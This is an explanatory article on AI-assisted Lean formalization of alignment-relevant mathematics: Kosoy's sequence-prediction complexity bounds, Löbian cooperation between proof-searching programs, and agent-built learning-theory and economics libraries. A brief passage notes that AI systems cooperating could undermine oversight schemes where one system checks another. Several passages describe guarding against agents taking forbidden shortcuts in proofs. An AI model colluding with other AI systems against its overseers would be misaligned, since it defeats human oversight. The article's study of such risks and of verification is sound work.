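Kosoy thinks the most serious criticism of the learning-theoretic agenda, and of agent foundations in general, is that the theory is far from any practical algorithm. In the forum post that introduced her series of papers, *Stringological sequence prediction I*, she describes the agenda's earlier models as either simplistic toys or algorithms that no computer could run. The toys include simple versions of the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines. The algorithms include AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. She wants learning algorithms that run in a reasonable time, handle a wide range of patterns, and come with a proof of how well they learn.

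Sequence prediction is a simple test case, but even there each of the usual methods has a limitation. Solomonoff induction, a mathematical version of Occam's razor, eventually does as well as any computable predictor but is uncomputable. Deep learning works very well in practice, but nobody has proved strong limits on its mistakes. Some statistical methods are fast and have such proofs, but among deterministic sequences, they often handle only periodic ones.

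Kosoy plans to extend her algorithms to random sequences and then to agents that act and seek reward. She expects that completing this plan would arguably solve inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the goal its developers trained it for. Most of the work remains to be done. When a reader asked how one of the algorithms would perform on ordinary text, she replied that any decent text predictor would probably have to handle random processes, and that the deterministic setting is just a toy model.

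### How a short description limits mistakes

No predictor does well on every sequence, because for any predictor there is a sequence in which every symbol differs from the one it predicts. Any bound on the number of mistakes therefore has to depend on the sequence. Kosoy measures the complexity C(x) of a word x (a finite string of symbols) by the size of its smallest description in some fixed format. She calls a predictor statistically efficient if there is a polynomial p such that, on every word x of length n, it makes at most (C(x) + 1) · p(log n) mistakes.

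A standard argument shows why short descriptions help. Suppose a word has a description of size m, one of N possible descriptions of that size. At each step, the predictor takes a majority vote among the descriptions that have been right so far. Every mistake eliminates at least half of them, so the predictor can make at most log₂ N mistakes. If a description consists of m items, each with five numbers no larger than n, then N is at most n^(5m) and the limit is 5m log₂ n. For a word of a million symbols with a description of 20 items, the limit is about 2,000 mistakes, or 0.2% of the guesses.

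Nobody could run this vote because there are too many descriptions to track. Kosoy's problem is to get a similar limit from an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in n.

She solved it for two formats in *Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026). One is the straight-line program, which builds a word by joining shorter pieces end to end and can reuse each piece any number of times. The other is the finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads the digits of a position from left to right and outputs the symbol at that position.

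The July paper covers automata that read the digits from right to left. One sequence they can compute is the Thue–Morse sequence, which begins 0110100110010110. Counting positions from 0, the symbol is 0 if the position has an even number of 1s in binary, and 1 otherwise. A two-state automaton can compute this in either direction. An automaton that reads from the right starts with the last binary digit, which determines whether the position is even or odd, so it splits the sequence into two interleaved ones. The symbols in even positions form the Thue–Morse sequence again, and those in odd positions form the same sequence with 0 and 1 swapped.

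To use automata, someone has to choose a number base, and most real data has no obvious one. Straight-line programs remove that choice for left-to-right reading. For right-to-left reading, Kosoy needed programs that interleave pieces instead of joining them. In her forum post on the July paper, *Stringological sequence prediction II*, she says the two operations resemble two ways of combining the decision problems that agents face, one in time and one in space.

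### Zipping and copying

The zip operation takes symbols from several words in turn and stops at the first missing symbol. Mayer gives the example

zip(abc, AB, 1234) = aA1bB2c.

After c, the next symbol should be the third one of AB, which does not exist.

A zipline program consists of vertices, each with a list of at least two children. A child is either a letter or another vertex, no vertex may lead back to itself, and the word at a vertex is the zip of its children's words. The size of the program is its number of edges, which is the total length of the lists. The zipline complexity of x, or ZLC(x), is the size of the smallest program whose word begins with x. A program can build the Thue–Morse sequence by zipping 0 and 1 in both orders to get 01 and 10, zipping those in both orders to get 0110 and 1001, and so on. After 20 rounds, this gives 1,048,576 symbols from a program with 78 edges.

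An arithmetic repetition system describes a word using literals and equations. A literal gives the symbol at one position. An equation states that the symbols along one evenly spaced set of positions match those along another. Every position must have a literal or be a copy of an earlier position. The arithmetic repetition complexity of a word x, ARC(x), is the smallest number of literals and equations needed to describe it.

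Mayer works through the word aaabbbb. The program has a vertex q with the list (a, b, b), whose word is abb. A second vertex zips q with itself, which gives aabbbb. The root zips that vertex with q, which gives aaabbbb. The lists have 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 entries, so the ZLC of aaabbbb is at most 7.

The program uses abb in three places, and the symbols of each copy land at evenly spaced positions.

| Copy of abb | Position of a | Position of first b | Position of second b |
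|---|---|---|---|
| Every fourth position from 0 | 0 | 4 | past the end |
| Every second position from 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Every fourth position from 2 | 2 | 6 | past the end |

To turn this program into an arithmetic repetition system, we find where each symbol of abb first appears. These positions, 0, 3 and 5, need literals. Position 1 can copy position 0, and position 4 can copy position 3. One more equation lets position 2 copy position 0 and position 6 copy position 4. The system has three literals and three equations, so its size is 6.

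The word also has a shorter description that ignores the program. It uses two literals, for the a at position 0 and the b at position 3, and two equations, one that copies each a to the next position and one that does the same for b. No system with three items describes the word, so its ARC is 4.

The table shows why the translation is hard in general. The copy that starts at 0 has the earliest a, but the copy that starts at 1 has the earliest b's. When the earliest copy changes in this way, a single equation cannot always copy a whole piece from one place to another, and this can happen very many times in a long word. Kosoy calls a program synchronous if all copies of a piece have the same spacing. The same copy is then earliest throughout, and she proved that ARC is never larger than the size of a synchronous program.

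### From a cube root to a fourth root

For programs in general, Kosoy proved that

ARC(x) ≤ 2(∛(2n) + 1) × ZLC(x),

and asked whether a factor of order n^(1/3) is really necessary. She had a practical reason to ask. The July paper contains a polynomial-time predictor whose number of mistakes is at most a constant times ARC(x) log n. If the factor could come down to a power of log n, the same predictor would be statistically efficient for zipline complexity too, and no known polynomial-time predictor is.

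Mayer answers that the right exponent is 1/4. Every word x of length n satisfies ARC(x) ≤ 2n^(1/4) × ZLC(x). For every large enough n, some word of 0s and 1s of that length has ARC(x) ≥ n^(1/4 − o(1)) × ZLC(x), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. For a word of a million symbols, the upper bound on ARC(x)/ZLC(x) falls from about 254 to about 63.

The upper bound depends on how long a widely spaced copy can stay ahead of a closely spaced one. Suppose the closer spacing is s. The wider copy starts less than s positions ahead and loses at least one position with every symbol, so it can still be ahead at symbol t only if t is less than s. By then it has passed position s × t, which is more than t². Since the word ends at position n, t must be less than √n.

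Each copy therefore leads for one unbroken stretch of symbols, and apart from one copy of each piece, all these stretches lie below √n. Giving each stretch its own equations leads to Kosoy's n^(1/3), because a piece can have about that many stretches and even a very short one may need two equations for each child. Mayer's proof instead handles every symbol in the crowded early part separately, up to a threshold proportional to a number μ, which contributes about μ per edge of the program. Beyond the threshold, few copies still take the lead, and their stretches contribute about √n/μ per edge on average. The total, μ + √n/μ, is smallest when μ = n^(1/4). Ignoring constants, if n is a million, the total per edge is 110 for both μ = 10 and μ = 100, and about 63 for μ = 32.

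The proof of the lower bound constructs words in which the lead changes often and copying hardly helps. Mayer calls them relay words because certain pieces appear in H places that take turns in the lead. Each time the lead changes, the new leader shows random bits that have not appeared earlier through the same edge. An equation that copies u of these independent bits is correct only by luck, with probability about 2^(−u). There are at most about n⁴ equations to consider, so when u is 5 log₂ n, the chance that any of them works is at most n⁴ × n^(−5) = 1/n, up to a constant. One equation can therefore account for at most about (log n)² of the new bits. Since there are about H new bits for every edge, ARC must exceed ZLC by a factor of about H/(log n)².

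In this construction, the spacings of the H copies differ by up to about H². To stay ahead for about H symbols, a widely spaced copy needs a head start of about H³. A head start is always less than the spacing, so the spacings must also be about H³. About H symbols at that spacing take up about H⁴ positions, so the word's length n must be about H⁴, and H is about n^(1/4).

### What this rules out for prediction

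Kosoy cannot get an efficient guarantee for zipline complexity just by applying her existing predictor and converting its bound. The theorem leaves open whether some other polynomial-time predictor has such a guarantee. It also does not show that her predictor makes many mistakes on relay words, since it concerns the size of descriptions, which only bounds the number of mistakes from above.

Under the converted guarantee, the predictor's share of wrong guesses on relay words still tends to zero as n grows, because their zipline complexity is about n^(1/2) and so their ARC is about n^(3/4). Kosoy is most interested in much simpler sequences, whose complexity grows only like a power of log n. For those, the new upper bound limits mistakes to about n^(1/4), and nobody knows whether the true number is far smaller.

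The result supports restricting the programs, which Kosoy had already begun to do. However, Mayer shows that restricting zipline programs to synchronous ones can increase the size of the smallest program for a word by nearly the same factor of n^(1/4). Kosoy's *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) goes further and considers layered zipline programs, which allow only certain numbers of children. These can express less, but they permit more efficient prediction.

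### Who did what

Mayer used Anthropic's Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's Codex running gpt-6-astra. The agents worked in rounds that Mayer started, stopped and redirected, for example by asking for a better exponent, simpler proofs or a different construction for the lower bound. The main discoveries came from both companies' systems.

| Result | System |
|---|---|
| First proof that the gap can grow like a power of n, with exponent 1/6 | Codex |
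| First upper bound of order n^(1/4), with an extra logarithmic factor | Codex |
| First lower bound with exponent 1/4 − o(1) | Claude Opus |
| Published proof of the upper bound and published form of the relay words | Claude Opus |
| Extension of the lower bound to every large length | Codex |
| Words with tiny ARC but very large ZLC | Codex |

Claude's published construction builds on earlier ones by both systems. Codex found the extension to every length while auditing the paper for errors.

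The working rules required a model from the other company to review each system's work blind, with a one-in-ten chance of an additional independent audit. Codex also audited the full paper four times. Three audits found errors, which the agents corrected and checked again, and the fourth raised a minor point that a change in the formalization made irrelevant. Mayer does not describe the errors, so they may have been slips in the prose or gaps in the arguments. Either way, AI reviews had not been enough to produce a correct paper, which is a good reason to want a Lean version as well.

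Claude agents wrote that version. It uses only Lean's standard axioms and covers every numbered definition, statement and proof step of the paper's own argument, except a few comparisons with other complexity measures that rest on other people's theorems. It includes Kosoy's result on synchronous programs but not her theorem about the predictor's mistakes. The combinatorics is therefore machine-checked, but its consequence for prediction still depends on a prose proof.

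Codex compared the formal statements with the text. Mayer checked the Lean definitions and statements for the upper bound, the lower bound and the corollary that the best exponent is 1/4. Mayer read and edited all of the main text, but read the appendices only to follow their arguments and checked just some of those arguments in detail. One of these checks showed that a proof about synchronous programs was missing its converse.

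This division of labour makes sense because the lower bound is only a claim that a suitable word exists. The definition of relay words takes several pages and involves prime numbers, random placements and specially built subprograms, but none of it appears in the final statement. The theorem would still be true if the formal definition differed from the one in the text. To know what the kernel has certified, a reader needs to understand only words, ARC and ZLC.

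Because Kosoy asked the question in prose, Mayer's definitions must also be compared with hers. Kosoy defines an evenly spaced set of positions with four numbers, while Mayer uses a start, a step and a length. The two definitions allow exactly the same sets, which is quick to confirm. Whether the Lean code is faithful to Kosoy's question depends on this equivalence as well as on the match between the code and Mayer's text.

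### Whether the Lean definitions came first

In the proposal to formalize alignment theory, the Lean definitions come first. Mayer gives no dates for them, but the order here seems to have been mostly the reverse. Kosoy published precise definitions in ordinary mathematical language in July. Mayer describes the formalization as part of verifying the results, and Codex checked the formal statements against the text, which would be odd if the text had come from the code. The definitions of relay words must have come after the question, since the agents invented them to answer it. The definitions of ARC and ZLC could have been in Lean from the start, but nothing in Mayer's account indicates that the agents needed them there to find the proofs.

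So a clear question in prose was probably enough. This is a favourable case, because Kosoy's definitions fill about a page and use only finite words, graphs and whole numbers. An AI system is unlikely to misunderstand them, and Mathlib already had the necessary background. A theory that uses less familiar objects might gain more from having its definitions in Lean early.

Later work can start from the Lean definitions. Mayer lists five open problems, and the most important for prediction is whether ARC(x) is always at most some fixed power of ZLC(x), up to a constant. If it is, Kosoy's predictor makes few mistakes on every sequence with a very small zipline program. The relay words do not settle this, because their ARC is only about the 3/2 power of their ZLC.

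## Decision theory: programs that cooperate by proving things about each other

Work in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, has come closest so far to following the order of work the proposal calls for. One group wrote definitions in Lean and then had AI systems prove theorems from them. The theorems are about programs that read each other's source code before playing a game, and they depend on a counterintuitive result in logic from 1955.

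### A Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. A player gets one more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Two players who reason this way both get 0, though both would get 2 if they cooperated.

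The situation changes if the players submit programs that can read each other's code before choosing. A player could submit CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Any other program gets at most 0 against CliqueBot, so when both players submit it, neither can gain by switching. But this cooperation is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy's code makes both copies defect.

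*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a sturdier program called FairBot. It searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Peano arithmetic can express claims about what a program does because programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

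Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is less obvious. Each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither has an instruction to go first. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do. All of them got it wrong at first, as Critch had.

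### Why two FairBots cooperate

The notation □φ stands for the statement that φ has a proof in Peano arithmetic. Löb's theorem states that if Peano arithmetic proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove □φ → φ only if it can prove φ. This is surprising because □φ → φ only means that if φ is provable, then φ is true, which most people would accept for any φ. If φ is "0 = 1", for example, □φ → φ means that Peano arithmetic never proves 0 = 1. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove that it is, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

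The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence ψ, which is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". If ψ has a proof, that proof can be checked in Peano arithmetic, so Peano arithmetic also proves □ψ. Together, ψ and □ψ give φ. This argument can itself be formalized in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves □ψ → □φ. Combined with the assumption □φ → φ, this gives □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ. So Peano arithmetic proves ψ, and hence □ψ, and φ follows.

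Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. The first FairBot cooperates if B has a proof, so □B → A. Likewise, □A → B. Peano arithmetic can prove both from the programs' code.
2. Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" can get a proof of A and a proof of B from it. So □(A and B) implies both □A and □B.
3. Together, these steps give □(A and B) → (A and B).
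4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B".
5. The proofs that the two programs are looking for therefore exist. Each program finds its proof and cooperates.

Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result. The argument uses only the rule that each program follows, so it also covers FairBots written in different programming languages. It doesn't work for mutual defection, because FairBot doesn't act on a proof that its opponent will defect. A program called CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. By the same reasoning, two CupodBots defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's.

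### Limits on proof length

The FairBot described so far could search forever. Critch's version checks only proofs of up to about k symbols and then stops. If k is too small for any useful proof, two such programs defect. For large k they cooperate, but proving this requires a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs.

Suppose the proof system can prove, for every large k, that if some statement about k has a proof of at most k symbols, then the statement is true. The bounded theorem says that the statement has such a proof once k is large enough. The argument for Löb's theorem is short, and k appears in it only as a number, which takes about log k symbols to write in binary. The proof therefore grows much more slowly than k and eventually fits within k symbols.

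One step in that argument goes from a proof of ψ in Peano arithmetic to a proof, also in Peano arithmetic, that such a proof exists. The length of the second proof doesn't matter when there is no limit on proof length, but with a limit, the step also requires showing that the second proof isn't too much longer than the first.

No computer could run these searches in practice, since even an alphabet of ten symbols gives 10^1000 strings of length 1,000. People instead work out what the programs would do by proving whether the searches would succeed.

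### Forty of 45 theorems

Colomban Duclaux, Riccardo Formenti and three colleagues formalized nine programs of this kind in Lean for a workshop paper, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026). They proved by hand the outcome of all 45 pairings, including each program against itself. They then built an AI pipeline that takes a strategy described in ordinary language and produces a Lean-verified theorem about how it plays. The pipeline re-proved 40 of the 45 theorems without human help.

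This is the closest anyone has come to testing the proposal. People had already defined programs, proof searches and outcomes, and machines worked from those definitions. The 89% success rate suggests that once such a library exists, further questions of the same kind take little effort to answer.

The pipeline's proofs of 40 of the 45 theorems are weak evidence about how it would do on harder questions. People had already proved all 45, so the pipeline never faced a statement that might be false or out of reach. The pairings also vary widely in difficulty. Pairing a program that always cooperates with one that always defects requires almost no analysis. In a library of eight programs that the same group studied later, only two search for proofs, so 21 of the 36 pairings involve no proof search. If the original nine were a similar mix, the pipeline could have proved many of its 40 theorems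 without Löb's theorem.

### The cost of one step

A much larger version followed in November. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines a proof system, S, for the programs to search. S is Peano arithmetic with two extra symbols, one for cooperating and one for defecting. The paper then uses Lean to prove theorems about S. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it, and "φ is provable within k symbols" is the arithmetic statement that some number encodes a proof of φ with at most k symbols. When a program in the library searches for a proof, Lean's definition of running the program depends only on whether a proof within the length limit exists, and does not carry out the search.

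The library adds no axioms to Lean's three standard ones. At an early stage, the proof that FairBot cooperates with itself depended on an unproved claim about how much one step in Löb's theorem lengthens a proof. That step turns a proof into a new proof that the original exists. Earlier work had assumed that the new proof's length is at most a fixed multiple of the original's. The November library proves a weaker bound, a degree-16 polynomial in the original's length. This bound is enough because the argument applies the step only to proofs whose length is at most a power of log k, and the 16th power of such a length is still far below k when k is large.

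This step took up 96,000 of the library's 159,000 lines. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models wrote most of the Lean, while the authors designed the definitions, statements and structure. The whole project took about two months. To understand what the theorems mean, a reader has to study ten definitions and trust Foundation, the existing Lean library for logic they rest on.

Formalization replaced an assumption with a theorem, but it took work that few people would have done by hand and did not change anyone's mind about whether FairBots cooperate.

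### New theorems and nine open cases

The November paper also settles some questions that researchers had listed as open in 2022. One was what happens when FairBot plays CupodBot. The proof swaps the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere, in the programs and in the proofs they search for. This turns each program into the other, so the swapped game is the original game with the players exchanged, and FairBot's action must be the opposite of CupodBot's. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the value of k.

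The group designed S with this argument in mind. S specifies only that the actions are 0 and 1 in some order, and every symbol counts equally toward a proof's length, so swapping the actions in a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Under an obvious alternative encoding, which fixes one action as 0 and the other as 1, a swap could make a valid proof invalid. If the field had agreed on that encoding a year earlier, the group would have had to change it to use this argument. The result holds for S and does not automatically carry over to other proof systems.

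Duclaux and colleagues state that they did not use AI to propose hypotheses or set the research direction, so the idea of swapping was presumably theirs. The November work is therefore a better test of whether AI can formalize new mathematics than of whether it can answer open questions from a bank of definitions.

The twelve programs form 78 pairings, and the library decides the outcome of 69. The other nine depend on an open question in logic. In one of the nine, FairBot plays a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is CupodBot. FairBot isn't CupodBot, so the other program finds no such proof and cooperates. FairBot would cooperate too if it could prove this in at most k symbols. But it would have to prove that a search through all proofs of up to k symbols fails, and that might take more than k symbols.

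If the proof fits, S can also prove, in about n symbols, that no proof of up to n symbols leads to a contradiction. Nobody knows whether S can do that, so the Lean theorem covers both cases. Both programs cooperate if the proof fits, and FairBot defects if it does not.

The same difficulty affects PrudentBot, a program that Barasz and colleagues prefer to FairBot. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. Proving this about FairBot requires knowing that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove about itself. The 2014 version therefore runs the second search in a stronger system that assumes this consistency. This version of PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself. Nobody knows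 whether it still does when both searches use S with the same limit k. The natural substitute for a stronger system is a larger limit for the second search.

### Equilibria

The outcome theorems let us treat the choice of program as a game. Duclaux and colleagues used ordinary software, not Lean, to find the equilibria of this game for the November paper's library of eight programs. The equilibria fall into three groups. In one group both players always cooperate, and in another both always defect. The third contains a single equilibrium in which each player picks at random among three programs, and both cooperate with probability 11/18. When the programs can't read each other's code, the only equilibrium is mutual defection.

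In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose FairBot with probability at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of these equilibria. The group also simulated 1,000 populations in which successful programs become more common, and all of them ended in full cooperation. These results assume that FairBot does not find its proof in time in the two undecided pairings among the eight programs. If it does, 959 of the 1,000 populations reach full cooperation.

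Cooperation between AI systems could undermine oversight plans in which one system checks or argues against another. In further experiments, programs had only partial information about their opponents, and more information generally led to more cooperation. However, equilibria depend on which programs are available, and results from eight small programs may not hold for two neural networks.

### Decisions that nobody knows how to define

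The theory does not say which program to submit. Barasz and colleagues looked for a satisfactory definition of an optimal program and did not find one. No program does best against every opponent, because an opponent can defect against that program and cooperate with all others. Even among programs that act only on what they can prove about each other's behaviour, if two ever behave differently, a third can cooperate with one and defect against the other. An AI prover cannot help with questions such as whether PrudentBot is optimal until someone defines "optimal".

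A deeper gap concerns logical counterfactuals, claims about what would follow if a mathematical fact were different. They are central to functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017. According to this theory, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere the procedure runs. Suppose two copies of an agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each copy gets 2 if the procedure outputs "cooperate" and 0 if it outputs "defect", so the agent should cooperate.

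Exact copies are the easy case. The problem is harder when the opponent runs an older version of the agent's procedure, or a different program that usually gives the same answer. To evaluate cooperation, the agent must ask what the opponent would do if the agent's own procedure output "cooperate". But the procedure's output is a mathematical fact. If that output is actually "defect", the agent is asking what would be true if a false mathematical statement were true, much like asking what would follow if 7 were even. A decision theory therefore needs a rule for which other facts would change too and which would stay the same.

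Ordinary logic gives no useful answer, because a false statement implies everything. The November library contains a machine-checked example of this problem. A program called DIMCID defects if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's defection. If there is a proof of that implication, DIMCID defects, so "DIMCID cooperates" is false and the implication is true. Since the implication would be true if it were provable, it is provable by Löb's theorem. So for large enough k, DIMCID defects against every opponent, including one that always cooperates. An example published in 2022 had DIMCID cooperating with that opponent, as one would expect if "implies" had its everyday meaning.

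The same thing can happen without an opponent. Suppose a program can take either $5 or $10. It first looks for a proof that taking $5 yields $5 and taking $10 yields nothing, and takes the $5 if it finds one. If such a proof exists, the program takes the $5, so the claim about the $10 is true only because the program never takes it. By Löb's theorem the proof does exist, so the program takes the $5. One can patch this program, for instance by having it look for other proofs first, but that doesn't provide a general account of what would have happened if the program had acted differently.

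Researchers have tried several definitions, including ones that restrict which proofs count and ones that assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, for example by using logical induction. None has become the accepted definition. Older parts of decision theory do not have this problem, and the expected utility theorem already has a Lean proof.

A theory can be formalized even when one of its definitions is missing. *Lean-Verified Handshake* (Ondras) studies AI agents that cannot read each other's code and rely on a trusted source to vouch for their commitments. The Lean code leaves the source unspecified, states explicitly that it must be truthful, and includes one example that meets this condition and one that does not. Someone could likewise write functional decision theory in Lean for any counterfactual relation that satisfies a given list of conditions. The arithmetic of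 choosing the best action would be easy, but settling the list would be difficult because people disagree about what it should contain.

AI provers could still help here by finding faults in proposed definitions. The argument about DIMCID takes only a few lines, yet an example that contradicts it was published. A prover that searched for such arguments whenever someone proposed a definition could quickly rule out bad candidates, although people would still have to come up with a good one.

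## What a shared library costs: statistical learning theory and economics

Each of the projects described so far formalized one theory for its own purposes. A library that many people can build on has to cover more material, and someone has to maintain it. Researchers have used AI agents to start such libraries in statistical learning theory and in economics, and have reported the time, code and money involved.

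### From a textbook theorem to Lean

Statistical learning theory studies how well a rule learned from a limited sample will do on new data. Suppose a developer tries many spam filters on 10,000 emails and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes. The winner may have been lucky, and the more filters the developer tries, the more likely this is. A generalization bound puts an upper limit on the gap between performance on the sample and performance on new data, for every candidate at once. Kosoy's agenda is an attempt to extend this kind of guarantee to agents.

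Let x₁, …, xₙ be independent draws from one distribution, and let fᵢ(x) be the loss of candidate i on x. Every loss lies between −b and b. The uniform deviation (UD) is the largest gap, over all candidates, between the average loss on the sample and the expected loss on a new draw.

The bound depends on how flexible the class of candidates is. To measure this, toss a fair coin for each data point to get a sign σₖ of +1 or −1, and find the candidate that maximizes |(1/n) Σ σₖ fᵢ(xₖ)|. The average of this maximum over all coin tosses and samples is the Rademacher complexity, R. A class that can match random signs can also match accidents of the sample, so a large R is a bad sign. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

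UD ≤ 2R + b√(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

The proof starts with a second sample of the same size. Randomly swapping corresponding points between the two samples leaves their distribution unchanged and introduces the random signs. This shows that UD is at most 2R on average. Replacing one data point changes UD by at most 2b/n. McDiarmid's inequality then implies that UD exceeds 2R + ε with probability at most exp(−ε²n/2b²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the last term of the bound on UD.

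For weighted sums in which the weight vector and the data vector both have length at most 1, R is at most 1/√n. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.020 + 0.024. So with 95% probability, the sample average of every such sum is within about 0.044 of its true average.

*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2026) proves this theorem in Lean. Mathlib supplied real numbers, probability measures and integrals, but Sonoda and colleagues had to choose or write a Lean form for everything else in the statement.

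| Object | Form in Lean |
|---|---|
| Class of candidates | A function that takes a candidate and a data point and returns a number |
| Independent sample | A point in the product of n copies of one probability space |
| Random signs | The finite set of all 2ⁿ lists of +1s and −1s |
| Complexity on one sample | An average over those lists of the largest signed sum |
| Rademacher complexity | The integral of that average over all samples |
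| Uniform deviation | The largest gap between a sample average and an integral |

These definitions are enough to state the inequality, but the theorem also needs conditions that textbooks often leave out. If a class has uncountably many candidates, as the weighted sums do, the largest value over the class may not be a measurable function of the sample, and then its average is not well defined. Mathlib assigns the value 0 to an integral that does not exist, so a formal version that omits these conditions could give such a class a complexity of zero.

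Sonoda and colleagues first proved the theorem for countable classes. They then extended it to classes in which a countable set of candidates comes arbitrarily close to all the others, as fractions do to real numbers, and in which the loss varies continuously with the candidate. They also had to prove that the expected loss varies continuously too. They could not find a ready-made result with these conditions in standard texts, so the formalization clarified the theory a little as well as checking it.

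The project took more than two years of mostly manual work. In many lemmas, a large fraction of the lines just prove that integrals exist or deal with largest values.

### Machine edits as untrusted proposals

FormalSLT, a Lean library for the same field, relies on AI agents. The 2026 workshop paper *From Agents to Axioms* describes how the library treats every machine-written edit as an untrusted proposal. An agent receives a target theorem, works in an isolated copy of the library and submits a proposed change, called a pull request. The change is merged only if the code compiles, automatic checks find no forbidden shortcuts, and the main theorems depend on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

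During a run of 61 hours and 39 minutes in May 2026, agents opened 67 pull requests. Sixty were merged, about one an hour, and the other seven were closed or superseded. The library then had 45 modules, 20,080 lines, and 412 theorems and lemmas. These totals cover the whole library and may include work from outside that run. None of the checks would detect a correct proof of the wrong statement.

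People were more involved in a third learning-theory project, *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026). *AI4SLT* reports that about 500 hours of supervised work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 produced about 30,000 lines. The model completed about 15% of the results and definitions on its own. It needed a proof sketch for another 30%, a full proof in ordinary language for 40%, and human intervention for the last 15%.

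When Zhang and colleagues gave the agent unstructured requests, about 70% of first attempts failed. The failure rate fell to about 15% when they supplied the exact statement, the names of useful lemmas, a detailed plan and strict limits on what the agent could do. One result still took four versions of the instructions because the agent was trying to use a lemma that applies only to nonnegative functions, and t log t is negative between 0 and 1. The fourth version included an instruction to shift the function first, and the agent succeeded on its next attempt. The model they used is now several generations old, and current models probably need less help.

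### A library built from one researcher's papers

Garg (2026) built *EconCSLib* around research papers instead of a list of topics. Garg, who works on economics and computation at Cornell Tech, set out to formalize his own publications and some classics of the field. By 11 June 2026 the public library had three partial papers and 11 complete ones, seven by Garg and four classics such as Gale and Shapley's 1962 paper on matching students to colleges. Garg has since renamed the project AppliedModelingLib. A separate project, *EconCSLib* (2026), has kept the old name and organizes concepts from across the field.

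An agent reads a paper, lists its definitions and theorems, and writes them and their proofs in Lean. It moves anything that other papers are likely to need into a shared library. Garg has written no Lean, but watches the agents and intervenes when they get stuck. In one case, an agent wrote long stretches of proof because it had not noticed that the paper's assumptions ruled out a zero denominator.

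Each paper has a short interface file with its definitions and theorem statements but not the proofs. To check this file, one model translates the Lean back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the paper, and another compares the result with the original. A dashboard shows the original statement, the Lean version and the back-translation together, so a person can record whether they match.

Models had judged 290 of the 14 papers' 293 entries correct, but by June a human had reviewed only ten on the dashboard. The reviewer marked eight as matching and two as uncertain, because those two relied on the shared library's definitions of convexity and of a minimum. A shared definition saves work for every later paper, but a mistake in it would affect all of them. Garg also admits that people unfamiliar with Lean, himself included, can't easily tell whether the code for Thompson sampling, a standard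 method of choosing under uncertainty, matches the term's usual meaning.

The work revealed several small errors in the papers, but no fatal ones. One of Garg's papers stated that giving more weight to a prior estimate always strictly reduces the variance of a product's rating. That variance is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the probability of a good review. If q is 0 or 1, the variance is already zero and cannot fall, so the Lean theorem excludes those cases.

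### Why three papers were incomplete

Two of the partial papers need results about computational complexity. One is a 2002 paper by Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham about auctions in which people bid on bundles of goods. Lean confirms that its fast approximate method works and that bidders have no reason to lie. Lean also confirms the paper's reductions, which show that a fast algorithm for one problem would yield a fast algorithm for another. But a reduction proves that the first problem is hard only if the second is, and the library assumes the standard hardness results without proving them.

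The second paper (Lipton et al., 2004) is about dividing indivisible goods fairly. Two of its sections are fully formalized. Another contains claims about how fast certain algorithms run, and these depend on a known result about integer programs, which are optimization problems with whole-number variables. Proving such claims in Lean requires defining a step of computation and then bounding the number of steps. The December 2024 post reports the same gap in complexity theory.

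One proposition in the third paper, on recommendation systems, needs the Laplace principle, a general result from analysis that the paper lacks. Checking the paper in Lean showed that another of its bounds was missing a factor of 2, but the corrected bound is still strong enough for the paper's conclusion.

Garg lists four ways to deal with a missing result: wait for another library to supply it, assume it, prove it, or find a proof that does not use it. Garg assumed the complexity results and labelled the papers partial. For a different paper, an agent found a proof that did not need a missing fact about linear programs. Alignment researchers would face the same choice. Assuming a well-known theorem seems reasonable as long as the assumption appears in the statement, but it would be riskier to assume a result that only a few people have checked.

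### The cost of the first version

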